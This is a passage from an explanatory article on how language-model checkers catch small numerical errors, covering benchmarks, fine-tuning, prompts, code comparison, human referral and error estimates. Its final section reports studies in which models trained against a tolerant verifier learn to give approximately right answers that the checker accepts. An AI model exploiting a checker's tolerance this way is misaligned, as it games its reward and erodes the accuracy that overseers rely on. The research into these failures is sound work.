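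A newer version of a model can behave quite differently from an older one. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of the correct accounts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged all of them. GPT-5.5 is the newest model in any of the tests described here, so these scores should not be applied to models released since mid-2026. The only safe way to find out how a new model does is to run the same test on it, which cost Panda between $1 and $5 for most models.

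### Small edits to a text and small errors in a number

A checker that catches small changes in a text doesn't necessarily catch small numerical errors. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 correct solutions to maths problems and had a language model replace one step in each with a plausible but wrong version. Another model then read the solution up to that step and judged whether that step followed from the earlier ones. OpenAI's o4-mini caught 92.0% of the wrong steps and wrongly rejected 10.4% of the original ones.

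Mittal and Arike grouped the wrong steps by how much of the original text they kept.

| Change to the step | Text in common | Steps | Caught by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only numbers changed | Above 90% | 130 | 93.1% |
| A mathematical operator changed | Above 90% | 117 | 94.9% |
| Minor rewording | 80% to 90% | 161 | 91.3% |
| Moderate rewording | 50% to 80% | 37 | 81.1% |
| Major rewording | Below 50% | 5 | 100% |

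o4-mini caught 93.1% of the number swaps but only 81.1% of the moderate rewordings. If it had judged steps by their overall resemblance to a correct one, it should have missed the number swaps most often, since they change the least text. Mittal and Arike suggest that a single changed number is easy to check against the earlier steps, while a moderate rewording makes that comparison harder and still sounds plausible. The 81.1% is based on 37 steps, with an interval of 66% to 90%, so the gap could be partly chance, but the results give no sign that swapped numbers were especially hard for this model.

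That doesn't contradict the fall in accuracy that Aarnes and Setty found, because the two tests measure different kinds of closeness. One of the number swaps changes "5! = 120" to "4! = 24". Most of the characters stay the same, but 24 is 80% below 120, so a test that grades errors by numerical distance would count it as a large error. Mittal and Arike didn't record how far apart the numbers were. A maths step also has an exact answer, whereas a news claim may contain a rounded figure that a reader would accept.

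The study also shows why a tester should ask the checker which number is wrong. When o4-mini had to find the bad step in a whole solution, it reported an error in 94.2% of the altered solutions but identified the bad step in only 68.0%. It also reported an error in 40.4% of the correct solutions. GPT-4.1 did worse on all three measures, with 89.3%, 57.6% and 54.9%. Some apparent detections in long texts are therefore false alarms about something other than the altered figure. For a detection curve, the tester can require the checker to name the wrong figure and count only the cases where it names the altered one.

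## Improving a checker by training, prompting and calculation

A developer whose checker accepts numbers that are almost right can retrain the model, change its instructions, or leave the comparison to ordinary code. Training has produced large gains in tests, but it can also give a model a new weakness.

### Training on altered numbers

Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3-8B on claims with altered numbers, a method called adversarial fine-tuning. They applied their six kinds of edit to the training claims, gave each edited claim the label that followed from the edit, and mixed edited and unedited claims in equal numbers.

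They used QLoRA, a cheap training method that leaves the model's own weights alone. For each selected weight matrix W, training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses

W + BA

apart from a constant factor. If W has d rows and k columns, and B has r columns, training changes r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. With r = 32, the value used here, that is 1.6% of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix.

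The table gives the share of claims that each version got right, with GPT-5.4 Pro for comparison.

| Training data | Unedited true claims | Edited claims that stayed true | Edited claims that became false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.35% | 84.92% | 62.80% |
| Unedited claims only | 95.83% | 95.78% | 8.65% |
| Unedited and edited claims | 93.18% | 91.38% | 97.67% |
| Edited claims only | 94.70% | 94.49% | 98.74% |
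| None (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 78.12% | 80.28% | 73.96% |

Ordinary training improved the model's scores on ordinary claims but made it nearly useless at catching altered ones. Adding edited claims to the training data fixed this with only a small rise in false alarms. The model wrongly flagged 6.8% of unedited true claims, compared with 4.2% after ordinary training and 13.7% for the untrained model.

The 97.67% includes masked numbers and added minus signs. The edit closest to a near miss is a spelled-out number that is 10% too high. On that edit, net detection rose from 57 to 87.5 points, compared with 67.5 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

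Masking and negation also inflate the smallest model's overall score. After the same training, a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters beat GPT-5.4 Pro by 14 points overall. But it caught only 77% of the wrong spelled-out numbers, against 86% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and it also did worse on approximations and ranges. On the four edits other than masking and negation, it averaged about 84%, compared with about 90% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The trained 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models both reached about 97%, so a developer who cares about near misses should probably use a model with at least 4 billion parameters.

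Aarnes and Setty also tried soft prompt tuning, which trains 20 extra input vectors and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. That version caught only 36% of the altered claims, fewer than the untrained model. They reused the settings from QLoRA, so different settings might have improved the result.

### Which edits the model needs to see

To find out which kinds of edit mattered, Aarnes and Setty retrained the model with one kind left out at a time. The table shows each retrained model's score on the kind left out of its training, with the fully trained model's score in brackets.

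| Edit left out of training | Wrong versions rejected | Correct versions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling out | 62.0% (96.3%) | 93.1% (91.2%) |
| Approximation | 97.8% (95.7%) | 54.0% (89.2%) |
| Range | 95.3% (95.8%) | 65.8% (93.2%) |
| Random replacement | 94.0% (99.5%) | – |
| Minus sign | 67.3% (98.1%) | – |
| Masking | 13.4% (100%) | – |

Aarnes and Setty call approximation redundant because the model caught wrong approximations without training on any. But it also rejected 46% of the correct ones. It had apparently learned to tend to reject "about" followed by a number that differs from the source, even though correct approximations normally take that form. Only random replacement seems safe to leave out of the training data.

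A model trained on random replacement alone had the same problem, but worse. It caught 94% of the wrong ranges but accepted only 18% of the correct ones. Training data with wrong numbers therefore has to include correct numbers in the same forms, or the model may learn to reject any number in those forms.

### Gains at each distance

Training improved the model at every distance from the original number. The last column gives the share of the untrained model's error rate that training removed.

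| Distance from the original number | Accuracy after training | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (value unchanged) | 96.07% | 5.9 points | 60% |
| Above 0, up to 10% | 95.49% | 7.5 points | 62% |
| Above 10%, up to 25% | 98.55% | 8.4 points | 85% |
| Above 25%, up to 50% | 99.39% | 5.3 points | 90% |
| Above 50%, up to 100% | 98.83% | 4.8 points | 80% |
| Above 100% | 99.60% | 2.9 points | 88% |

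The gain in points was largest for changes below 25%. Aarnes and Setty take this as evidence that the model compares quantities. They argue that if it had only learned to recognise traces of editing, it should have improved equally on all edits, or most on the most conspicuous ones.

I don't think the pattern can carry that argument.

The untrained model was already right on 96.7% of the largest changes, so training could add at most 3.3 points there. Among the changed values, training removed the smallest share of errors on changes of up to 10%. One of the editing rules also raises numbers by exactly 10% in both the training and the test claims, so the model may have learned to recognize that gap.

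Results on other datasets are encouraging but have the same limitation, because the test claims went through the same kinds of edit. On Spanish claims that an edit had made false, the trained model caught 97.1% and always gave a usable verdict, despite training only on English. It still rejected about 20% of the edited claims that remained true, about the same share as the untrained model rejected when it gave a readable answer. On AVeriTeC, a set of English claims from fact-checking sites, training raised coverage from 62.5% to 100% but made no clear difference to accuracy on the claims that both models answered.

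Aarnes and Setty ran each training setup once, used only Qwen3 models, and always supplied the correct evidence. A checker that has to search for its own evidence would probably do worse.

### When the evidence changes instead of the claim

VitaminC pairs each claim with a Wikipedia sentence before and after a real revision. Its claims contain no artificial edits, so it is a better test of whether the model compares numbers.

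The "prompt" rows show the model trained on edited claims with different instructions.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Both verdicts right | Wrongly accepts the claim | Wrongly rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 84.25% | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| Trained on edited claims | 54.45% | 31.5% | 15.0% |
| – with step-by-step prompt | 46.15% | 44.2% | 10.7% |
| – with counterexample prompt | 53.74% | 23.2% | 24.2% |
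| – with threshold prompt | 69.16% | 19.5% | 12.1% |
| Trained on VitaminC | 96.56% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Trained on both | 97.15% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The training that had helped so much on edited claims lowered the model's score by 30 points here. This model accepted "$24.9 million" as support for "more than $25 million", apparently because it checked only whether the two numbers were close.

The loss of written reasoning may also have contributed. The untrained model wrote several hundred tokens before each verdict, while the trained one gave only a verdict of about 15 characters, whatever the prompt asked for. VitaminC's evidence is also much shorter than the articles in the training data, with a median of 26 words compared with 535.

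Training on 16,000 VitaminC examples solved the problem on VitaminC but not elsewhere. That model scored 80.9% on the original fact-checking test, compared with 97.5% for the model trained on edited claims. Training on both kinds of data gave 98.2% on the fact-checking test and the best result on VitaminC. Developers should therefore include training examples in which the evidence changes, especially ones with numbers just above or below a bound.

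Much of the gain over the untrained model came from producing readable answers rather than more accurate verdicts. The untrained model gave 704 unreadable answers out of 11,887, and the scores in the table count them as errors. On its readable answers, it got 96.7% of individual verdicts right, compared with 98.05% for the model trained on VitaminC.

Many training programs delete examples with duplicate claims, and in VitaminC this removes one half of every pair. It would have cut Aarnes and Setty's 16,000 examples to 7,987 and eliminated the contrast that makes them useful. They avoided this by treating two examples as duplicates only if both the claim and the label matched.

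### Warnings and rules in the prompt

Changing the prompt takes far fewer resources than training, but it can make a model stricter without making it more accurate. The *NumPert* prompt from Aarnes and Setty includes a warning that numbers may not match, and all six of its examples are labeled "false".

The table shows what happened to Qwen3-32B, without its reasoning mode, when they added the warning.

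| Form of the number | Wrong versions rejected | Correct versions accepted | Net detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelled out | 58.78% → 73.71% | 85.88% → 72.74% | 44.7 → 46.5 points |
| Approximation | 78.24% → 89.41% | 73.53% → 58.82% | 51.8 → 48.2 points |
| Range | 80.32% → 89.36% | 62.23% → 44.41% | 42.6 → 33.8 points |

The model caught more errors in all three forms, but it also rejected more correct numbers. Net detection hardly changed for spelled-out numbers and dropped for the other two forms. The result for spelled-out numbers is the most relevant to near misses, because those numbers were only 10% off.

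The effect depends on the model and its settings. Net detection for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose by 1 to 11 points on all three forms when its reasoning mode was off, but fell on all three when it was on. A new prompt should therefore be tested on correct numbers as well as wrong ones.

Aarnes and Setty tried a counterexample prompt on VitaminC, a version of the *NumPert* warning. It reduced wrong acceptances from 31.5% to 23.2% but raised wrong rejections from 15.0% to 24.2%. Their threshold prompt instead gave the rule that a claim with a bound is true only if the value in the evidence satisfies it, and explained that being close isn't enough. This prompt reduced both kinds of error and recovered about half of the 30 points lost through training.

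Results were worse with the step-by-step prompt, which instructed the model to extract the numbers, put them in the same form and compare them. But the trained model did not follow the instruction to work in steps, so this is little evidence of how the prompt would work on a model that still follows instructions.

Another common suggestion is to break a claim into smaller claims. Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, tried this on numerical claims in a fact-checking competition and found no improvement. They suspect the splitting step added noise.

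Prompts are more useful for telling a model which conventions to follow. With the warning, Qwen3-32B rejected 68% of masked claims, up from 16%, because one of the examples specified that a masked number counts as false. A prompt can likewise specify how much error "about" allows. Examples can also keep answers in the required format. When Aarnes and Setty gave Qwen3-8B one true and one false example, the share of unreadable answers on claims that had become false fell from 17.9% to 2.4%, although net detection on spelled-out numbers stayed about the same.

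### Leaving the comparison to code

A language model can read the claim and the evidence and write down both numbers and the relation between them. A fixed program can then compare the numbers, using only the rule its developer set for how close they must be.

In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) measured what each part of this division contributes. They tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on medical calculations such as estimating kidney function from a patient's notes. The table covers the 440 cases for which they had a hand-written function.

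| Source of the values | What does the calculation | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | The model | 83.6% | 91.5% |
| Supplied | A program the model writes | 84.2% | 98.6% |
| Supplied | A hand-written function | 100% | 100% |
| Extracted by the model | A hand-written function | 97.1% | 97.5% |

The hand-written function did better with values the model had to find itself than the same model did when it was given the correct values and calculated the answer. Letting the model write the program was less dependable. It made almost no difference for the smaller model, and across all 1,100 cases it helped one other small model and made another worse. Some of the remaining mistakes came from the model converting units unnecessarily.

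In medicine, these 22 hand-written functions handled only 40% of the cases. Limited coverage matters less for comparing two numbers, because equality, rounding, ranges and bounds need only a few functions. It is still a problem for claims that require a calculation first, such as a growth rate.

Larger models can benefit from code too. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Claude Opus 4.7 looked for numerical errors planted in astrophysics papers, some as small as a change in the second decimal place. With the same detailed instructions, it caught 79.1% of them when it read each paper in a single pass and 91.1% when it worked as an agent that could run code. On machine-learning papers, which contained less to calculate, the improvement was not significant. A model that has tools may also not use them. With a one-sentence prompt, the agent wrote no scripts and caught 42.2% of the errors in the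 astrophysics papers.

A fixed pipeline makes sure that the code runs, but it may check fewer numbers. The pipeline in the same study caught 80.0% of the astrophysics errors, 11 percentage points less than the agent. Its two extractors must agree on a number, and a third model must find the same number when it rereads the passage without seeing their answer. This should prevent many misreadings, but it may also explain some of the missed errors, because the code never checks numbers on which the models disagree.

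Code can also do the extraction, but it is brittle. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) used both code and language models to check what automated phone agents had said. The code extracted spoken figures by matching patterns, and two language models matched its results on 223 and 221 of 224 checks. Elsewhere in the test, the code's mistakes included misreading postal codes and confusing the number of instalments with the length of a loan. Li and Liu found a similar weakness in their detector of invented figures. Six of its seven false alarms about currency amounts came from summaries that had correctly copied a number written in a form such as "$X million" from the source.

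Developers who control the program that writes the text can avoid some of this extraction. Solatorio has the language model attach an identifier to each number that links it to a database record. Code then looks up the record and applies the chosen rule. A number without an identifier stays unverified, even if it is correct.

### The $24.9 million claim, step by step

Suppose the claim is "The film grossed more than $25 million" and the evidence is "The film grossed $24.9 million". The model should extract these fields.

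| | Value | Scale | Unit | Quantity | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 25 | million | dollars | film's takings | more than |
| Evidence | 24.9 | million | dollars | film's takings | equal to |

The code converts the values to 25,000,000 and 24,900,000. The source's rounded figure could stand for anything from L = $24.85 million to U = $24.95 million. For a claim of "more than b", the code can then apply a rule with three outcomes:

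- accept if L > b
- reject if U ≤ b
- otherwise, refer the claim to a person

Here U is $24.95 million and b is $25 million, so the code rejects the claim. If the source had given "$25.0 million", the range would run from $24.95 million to $25.05 million, and the code would refer the claim because the rounded figure is too imprecise to show whether the claim is true.

The arithmetic is now safe, but the code can still reach the wrong verdict if it gets the wrong inputs or the wrong rule.

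| Mistake | What the code compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model drops "more than" | 24.9 rounds to 25 | Wrongly accepts |
| The model picks the film's worldwide takings, say $31 million, when the claim is about one country | 31 is more than 25 | Wrongly accepts |
| The model treats the source's figure as pounds and converts it at $1.30 | 32.4 is more than 25 | Wrongly accepts |
| The model drops "million" from the evidence | 24.9 is less than 25,000,000 | Rejects, for the wrong reason |
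| The developer allows a 5% tolerance on every comparison | 24.9 is within 5% of 25 | Wrongly accepts |

The first mistake brings back the error the code was meant to prevent. A simple safeguard is to search the claim for phrases such as "more than", "at least" and "under", and refer it if one appears but the extracted relation is "equal to". The code can also confirm that each extracted number appears in the original text. Neither check would catch the worldwide takings, because that number does appear in the text.

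The effect of an extraction mistake depends on whether the claim gives an exact figure or a bound. A wrongly extracted number will rarely match an exact figure, so most mistakes with these claims cause false alarms. Any number on the right side of a bound will pass, so a mistake can easily hide an error in the claim.

The tolerance problem occurs in real designs. *CHI* (2026), a method for scoring summaries, extracts numbers and accepts any within 5% of a number in the source, to allow for rounding. It also accepts numbers that follow from arithmetic on the source's figures, which makes a wrong number more likely to match.

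*RAGShield* (2026) argues for comparing extracted values instead of embeddings, using the example of a tax deduction changed from $15,000 to $65,000. Code would catch that change easily, but the altered figure is more than four times the original, so the example doesn't show whether the rest of a system can handle an error of 1%.

### Sending borderline values to a person

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, tested a checker of this kind on wrong values within 5% of the true one. The checker extracts the value, unit, period and company from a financial claim and matches them with cells in a table. For derived figures such as profit margins, it finds the formula and recalculates the result, allowing a tolerance of 0.5%. A trained language model gives the verdict.

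The system caught 90.2% of errors overall but only 71.4% of the near misses. The near-miss test had 50 claims, so the 95% interval is wide, at about 58% to 82%. Most of the missed errors were differences of 0.3 percentage points or less, or currency amounts within 2% of the true value. An exact comparison of correctly extracted values would have caught these, so the misses probably come from the models used alongside it. Guo and colleagues say that close values confuse the model that pairs claims with evidence.

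They also tried numerical thresholds, which caught 89% of the near misses but raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 points. That would mean 83 more claims to review for every 1,000 correct ones. A confidence score might make review more selective, but theirs scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, and they say it needs more calibration. Where small errors have serious consequences, they recommend that a person check every numerical claim.

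Where that is too expensive, a checker can refer the cases that its rules can't settle:

- the source's rounded figure could fall on either side of a bound
- the claim says "about", and the result depends on how much error that allows
- two extractions of the same number disagree
- the source gives two values for the same quantity, such as an original figure and a later correction

Two of these often cause false alarms. In *FinGround*, hedged language accounted for 52% of the false alarms and restated figures for 31%.

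Referral works better if the reviewer can see why the checker stopped. In a four-week pilot by Guo and colleagues, 24 financial analysts most valued explanations that put the two conflicting figures side by side. They also preferred being referred to the exact table cell rather than a paragraph, because they could check a number in seconds instead of minutes.

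## Estimating which errors get through in use

A test measures a checker's recall at chosen distances from the true value. People who rely on the checker need to know how many wrong numbers will get past it and how serious those errors will be. Both depend on the checker and on which errors writers make.

### The errors that remain

Suppose a batch of documents contains 100 wrong numbers, of which 50 are near misses and 50 are gross errors. The checker catches 80% of the near misses and 99% of the gross errors. (All these figures are invented.) The expected number of missed errors is

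50 × (1 − 0.80) + 50 × (1 − 0.99) = 10 + 0.5 = 10.5

Near misses made up half of the errors before the check and make up about 95% of those that remain. The checker therefore leaves mostly errors that a human reader would also find hard to spot.

The mix of errors matters as much as the recall. The table applies the same checker to three different mixes of 100 errors.

| Near misses | Gross errors | Expected misses | Overall recall | Near misses among the misses |
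|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 2.9 | 97.1% | 69% |
| 50 | 50 | 10.5 | 89.5% | 95% |
| 90 | 10 | 18.1 | 81.9% | 99% |

Overall recall on a test set carries over to real documents only if their errors have a similar mix of distances from the correct values. Multiplying the recall at each distance by the number of errors expected at that distance gives a safer estimate of how many the checker will catch.

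How often a flag is right depends on the false alarm rate. If the 100 errors in the middle row are among 1,000 numbers and the false alarm rate is 10%, the checker flags 89.5 wrong numbers and 90 correct ones, so about half of its flags are right. It accepts 820.5 numbers, of which 1.3% are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 numbers were wrong, fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

The calculation also works backwards, from the share of numbers that a checker flags to the share that are wrong. Write p for the share flagged, r for recall and f for the false alarm rate. The estimated share of wrong numbers is

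e = (p − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes in terms of a judge's accuracy on each class. In the example, p is 17.95%, so e is 7.95 divided by 79.5, which gives the correct value of 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring r and f on a sample that people have labelled.

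The estimate becomes inaccurate when that sample differs from the documents in use. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the error a mismatch causes in the estimate grows in proportion to 1 / (r − f). If the false alarm rate in use is actually 12%, the estimate in the example rises from 10% to 12.3%. With a checker whose recall is only 40%, the same mismatch would raise it to 16%.

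### After an attempted correction

Many systems go on to ask a language model to correct each flagged number. Polat and colleagues give a formula for the share of answers that are still wrong afterwards:

e₁ = e₀ (1 − r_d r_p) + (1 − e₀) φ ρ

- e₀ is the share of answers that are wrong before correction, and e₁ the share after it. Both count only answers that commit to a value.
- r_d is detection recall, the share of wrong answers that the checker flags while the system is running.
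- r_p is repair success, the share of flagged wrong answers that the model puts right once it sees the reference value.
- φ is the false alarm rate.
- ρ is the share of wrongly flagged correct answers that the model then makes wrong.

For molecular formulas, e₀ was 22%, r_d was 0.82 and r_p was 0.97. Leaving out the second term, which covers the harm from false alarms, gives

0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 4.5%

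The observed rate was 4%. The formula's estimate should be close to this, because the formula only tracks where each answer ends up. It is useful for showing which rate limits a system's performance.

For formation energy, the error rate fell only from 31% to 24%, mainly because the checker caught just 19% of the wrong values. Correcting every error it caught would have lowered the rate to about 25%, so the rest of the drop probably came from answers that happened to change between runs. One model, Qwen3-235B, started with an error rate of 59% and did not improve, because the checker caught none of its 57 errors.

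The 19% is also lower than the 31% the same checker caught in a test on saved answers. In the running system, the model has to output the value again in a form the checker can read, and it doesn't always do so. A developer who put the 31% into the formula would overestimate how many errors the checker catches in use.

Flagging more errors doesn't help if the model has nothing to correct them with. Polat and colleagues added a second detector that flagged a value when repeated answers disagreed. Detection rose to about 94%, but the error rate didn't fall. The new detector didn't supply a reference value, and when the model regenerated flagged answers, only 46% were right. The detector also flagged 94% of the correct values from one model, Claude Sonnet 5.

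Correcting wrong numbers doesn't necessarily make final answers more accurate. On 52 tasks that used these numbers, such as calculating a molar mass from a formula, accuracy was 83% without correction and 80% when the system corrected only the inputs. Accuracy rose to 90% when the system also checked the final result.

### How close real errors are

Applying the selection effect requires knowing how often real errors are near misses. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) provides one of the more detailed counts. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against passages from the guidelines. The researchers repeated this three times with each of four search settings, then read all 606 claims that the checker rejected on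 its first pass.

Only 284 of the checker's 606 flags were correct. Another 235 were the checker's mistakes, 50 concerned claims that another source supported, and 37 concerned claims that followed a different version of the guideline. The correct flags came from 59 distinct hallucinations, which a doctor confirmed. Of these, 25 (42%) were wrong numeric thresholds, 14 were errors in the strength or logic of a recommendation, and 6 were invented attributions. Masimov and colleagues describe most of the errors as near misses, but they did not record how far each wrong number was from the correct one, so the 42% covers all wrong thresholds, not just those within 5% or 10% of the correct value.

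Those are the errors that the checker caught. To find some that it had missed, the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. Five were wrong, all by small deviations. Two gave the threshold for a fast heart rhythm as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, an error of 2.9%. Another wrongly excluded 130 from a target range for blood pressure. Of the other two, one widened a group of patients and one overstated a recommendation. Five cases are too few for a reliable percentage, but they are consistent with the selection effect.

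The sample deliberately included every claim that a second model had disputed, so 5% would overstate the miss rate. Weighting each group by its share of the accepted claims gives

(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) = 3.2%

with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. Applied to all 14,274 accepted claims, that is about 452 errors. Set against the 284 errors caught, it puts the checker's recall at roughly 39%, though the interval allows anything from 23% to 75%.

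Masimov and colleagues also report that 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error. This figure is too low because it counts only errors the checker was still rejecting at the end. If the 452 accepted errors each ended up in a different answer, they would affect 24% of the 1,920 answers. The true share is probably lower, since some answers would contain several errors, but it can't be determined from the checker's own flags.

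Correction can also introduce errors. In the audit, the checker flagged 75 distinct claims by mistake, and the model made 15 of them wrong when it rewrote them, so ρ is about 20%. Suppose a system has that ρ, a false alarm rate of 5%, and the detection and repair rates from the molecular formulas. If 1% of its answers are initially wrong, correction would raise the error rate to about 1.2%.

Evidence from finance looks different. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson studied letters between companies and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about accounting errors. In most cases, the error exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a lot, although managers called it too small to matter. But someone had already found these errors and the SEC had asked about them, so small ones are probably underrepresented.

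The size of an error also depends on what it is compared with. If a company's earnings are a tenth of its revenue, an error of 2% of revenue equals 20% of earnings. A program that checks the revenue figure could therefore count the error as a near miss even though it is large for an investor.

Neither count applies to a newsroom or a law firm, where the numbers and the writers' habits are different. An organisation can make its own estimate by taking a random sample of the numbers its checker accepted, having someone compare them with the sources, and recording how far each wrong number is from the correct one.

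### When a small error matters

The size of an error is a poor guide to its consequences. A wrong number changes a decision when a cut-off lies between the stated value and the true one. Suppose a drug has a maximum daily dose of 50 mg and a patient's record gives the dose as 49 mg when it is 51 mg. This 4% error hides an overdose. A p-value of .049 printed in place of .051 is also 4% off, and it makes the result appear significant at the usual .05 threshold when it isn't.

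When the wrong number is a cut-off, the error affects everyone whose reading falls between the correct value and the wrong one. For example, a heart rhythm reading of 172 meets the guideline's threshold but not the one in the model's answer.

Other small errors don't affect an article's main point. An article that says a film took in $24.8 million and lost money on a budget of $60 million is still right about the loss if the film actually took in $24.9 million.

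These differences affect how much the selection effect matters. In the invented example, the checker let through 10 near misses and half a gross error. If every gross error does harm but only one near miss in 20 crosses a cut-off, the two kinds of error do equal harm. If every near miss does harm, as it might in a table of dose limits, near misses cause about 95% of the harm.

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) warns against relying on the 5% rule of thumb for materiality in company accounts. Mondaq's *New SEC Release on Materiality in Financial Statements* explains that the SEC's staff accept 5% as a first step but require further analysis.

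The bulletin also tells companies to judge errors both individually and together, according to the Journal of Accountancy (1999). Four errors that each raise earnings by 2% add up to 8%. A checker that tests each figure separately with a 5% tolerance would pass all four.

### People who stay inside the tolerance

The estimates so far assume that writers make errors without regard to the checker. But someone who knows the checker's tolerance can choose errors that fall within it.

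That was happening in company accounts before the bulletin. The SEC said its chairman, Arthur Levitt, had raised the subject because more companies were using "immaterial" adjustments to manage their reported earnings. Levitt said in a speech, quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*, that companies "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling". The bulletin warns that an intentional misstatement may be illegal even if it is immaterial.

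Deliberate errors make the estimate unreliable because they shift the mix of errors towards the ones the checker misses. A numeric matcher with a 5% tolerance catches no errors of 4%, whatever its recall on a broader test.

Second, the errors tend to be in the same direction. Suppose a company misstates each of its ten $100 million revenue sources by 4%. If the errors were randomly high or low, they would partly cancel, and the total would typically be off by about $13 million. If the company overstates all ten, the total is $40 million too high, even though no single figure exceeds the tolerance.

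### Models trained against a checker

Language models can end up exploiting a tolerance without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a question, a program checks each one, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. A common method compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

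If the checker accepts one of the four answers, that answer gets a positive advantage and the others get a negative one. If it accepts all four, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested what a tolerance does in this setting. The researchers trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and set the checker to accept some wrong answers. The table shows how often each trained model's first attempt was right, according to an exact check.

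| Wrong answers that the checker accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random 20% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| A random 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| All within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| All within 100% of the true value | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| All containing the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random did much less damage than accepting every answer within 10%, because a model can learn to get close but can't learn which errors will be accepted at random. By about step 50 of 500, the checker with a tolerance was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the models had little left to learn from. Tightening the tolerance from 100% to 10% raised the final scores by only 2 to 4 points.

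A third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, could already get close to the right answer before training. Its accuracy fell during training at every tolerance tested except 0.01%, where it stalled. The answer checker that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 uses that same tolerance, although *Where the Verifier Fails* did not test how the checker affects training.

Random errors are easier to deal with. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, assume that the checker accepts a fixed share ρ₀ of wrong answers and rejects a fixed share ρ₁ of correct ones. They then replace each reward R, which is 1 or 0, with

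(R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

This has the same form as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With ρ₀ at 10% and ρ₁ at 20%, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker.

In one test, Cai and colleagues made the checker reject correct answers at a rate that depended on their format, which violated the correction's assumption about errors. A small model averaged 20.3% across six maths benchmarks before training, 17.6% after training on the faulty rewards, and 31.2% after training with the correction. But the checker still accepted a constant 20% of wrong answers, regardless of how close they were to the correct ones. If a checker allows a tolerance, the share of wrong answers it accepts can climb towards 100% during training. The denominator in the correction formula then approaches zero, and the correction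 breaks down.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the same quantity, recall minus the false alarm rate, determines whether training works. If it is above zero, the checker's errors mostly slow learning; if it is zero or below, more training doesn't help. A tolerance that starts well above zero on this measure can become useless as the model adapts.

Some studies have found that faulty rewards do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write short programs and reversed the test results for a random share of the groups of answers. With up to 20% reversed, the final score stayed within 1 point of normal training, although the interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The reversals changed each time the model saw a problem, so the experiment didn't test a checker that makes the same mistake every time.

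*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes earlier findings of robustness on this ground, since most real checkers follow fixed rules. It also attributes one well-known result to correct answers in data that was supposed to contain only wrong ones.

The strongest evidence for a small effect comes from an experiment with a checker in real use. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small programming model with either the original tests for a set of tasks, about three per task, or about a hundred stricter ones. The original tests let through many wrong programs, always the same ones, and inflated the reward by 8.37 points. Yet on new tasks the two versions of the model differed by only 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. An audit found real bugs in about half of the wrongly rewarded programs, so overly strict tests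 don't fully explain the small difference.

Zhang found that the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 steps of training. The model already produced those programs before training and doesn't seem to have learned to exploit gaps in the tests. Each gap let through particular wrong programs for a particular task, so there may have been no general habit to learn. Approximate arithmetic is a general habit, because it earns the reward on every question. That may explain why Egashira and colleagues found much more damage, but the studies also differ in their models and tasks, and neither tested a fact-checker.

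Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than how often they occur. Nearly all the error rates they found were measured on a fixed set of answers, but when a checker is used to train a model, the model's answers keep changing.

Anyone estimating how many errors will get through therefore needs to measure recall again on the trained model's output, with an exact check that was not used in training. Ranking two checkers by their earlier recall figures can even put them in the wrong order. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted answers by allowing errors only above the true value, or only below it. The narrower range accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate.
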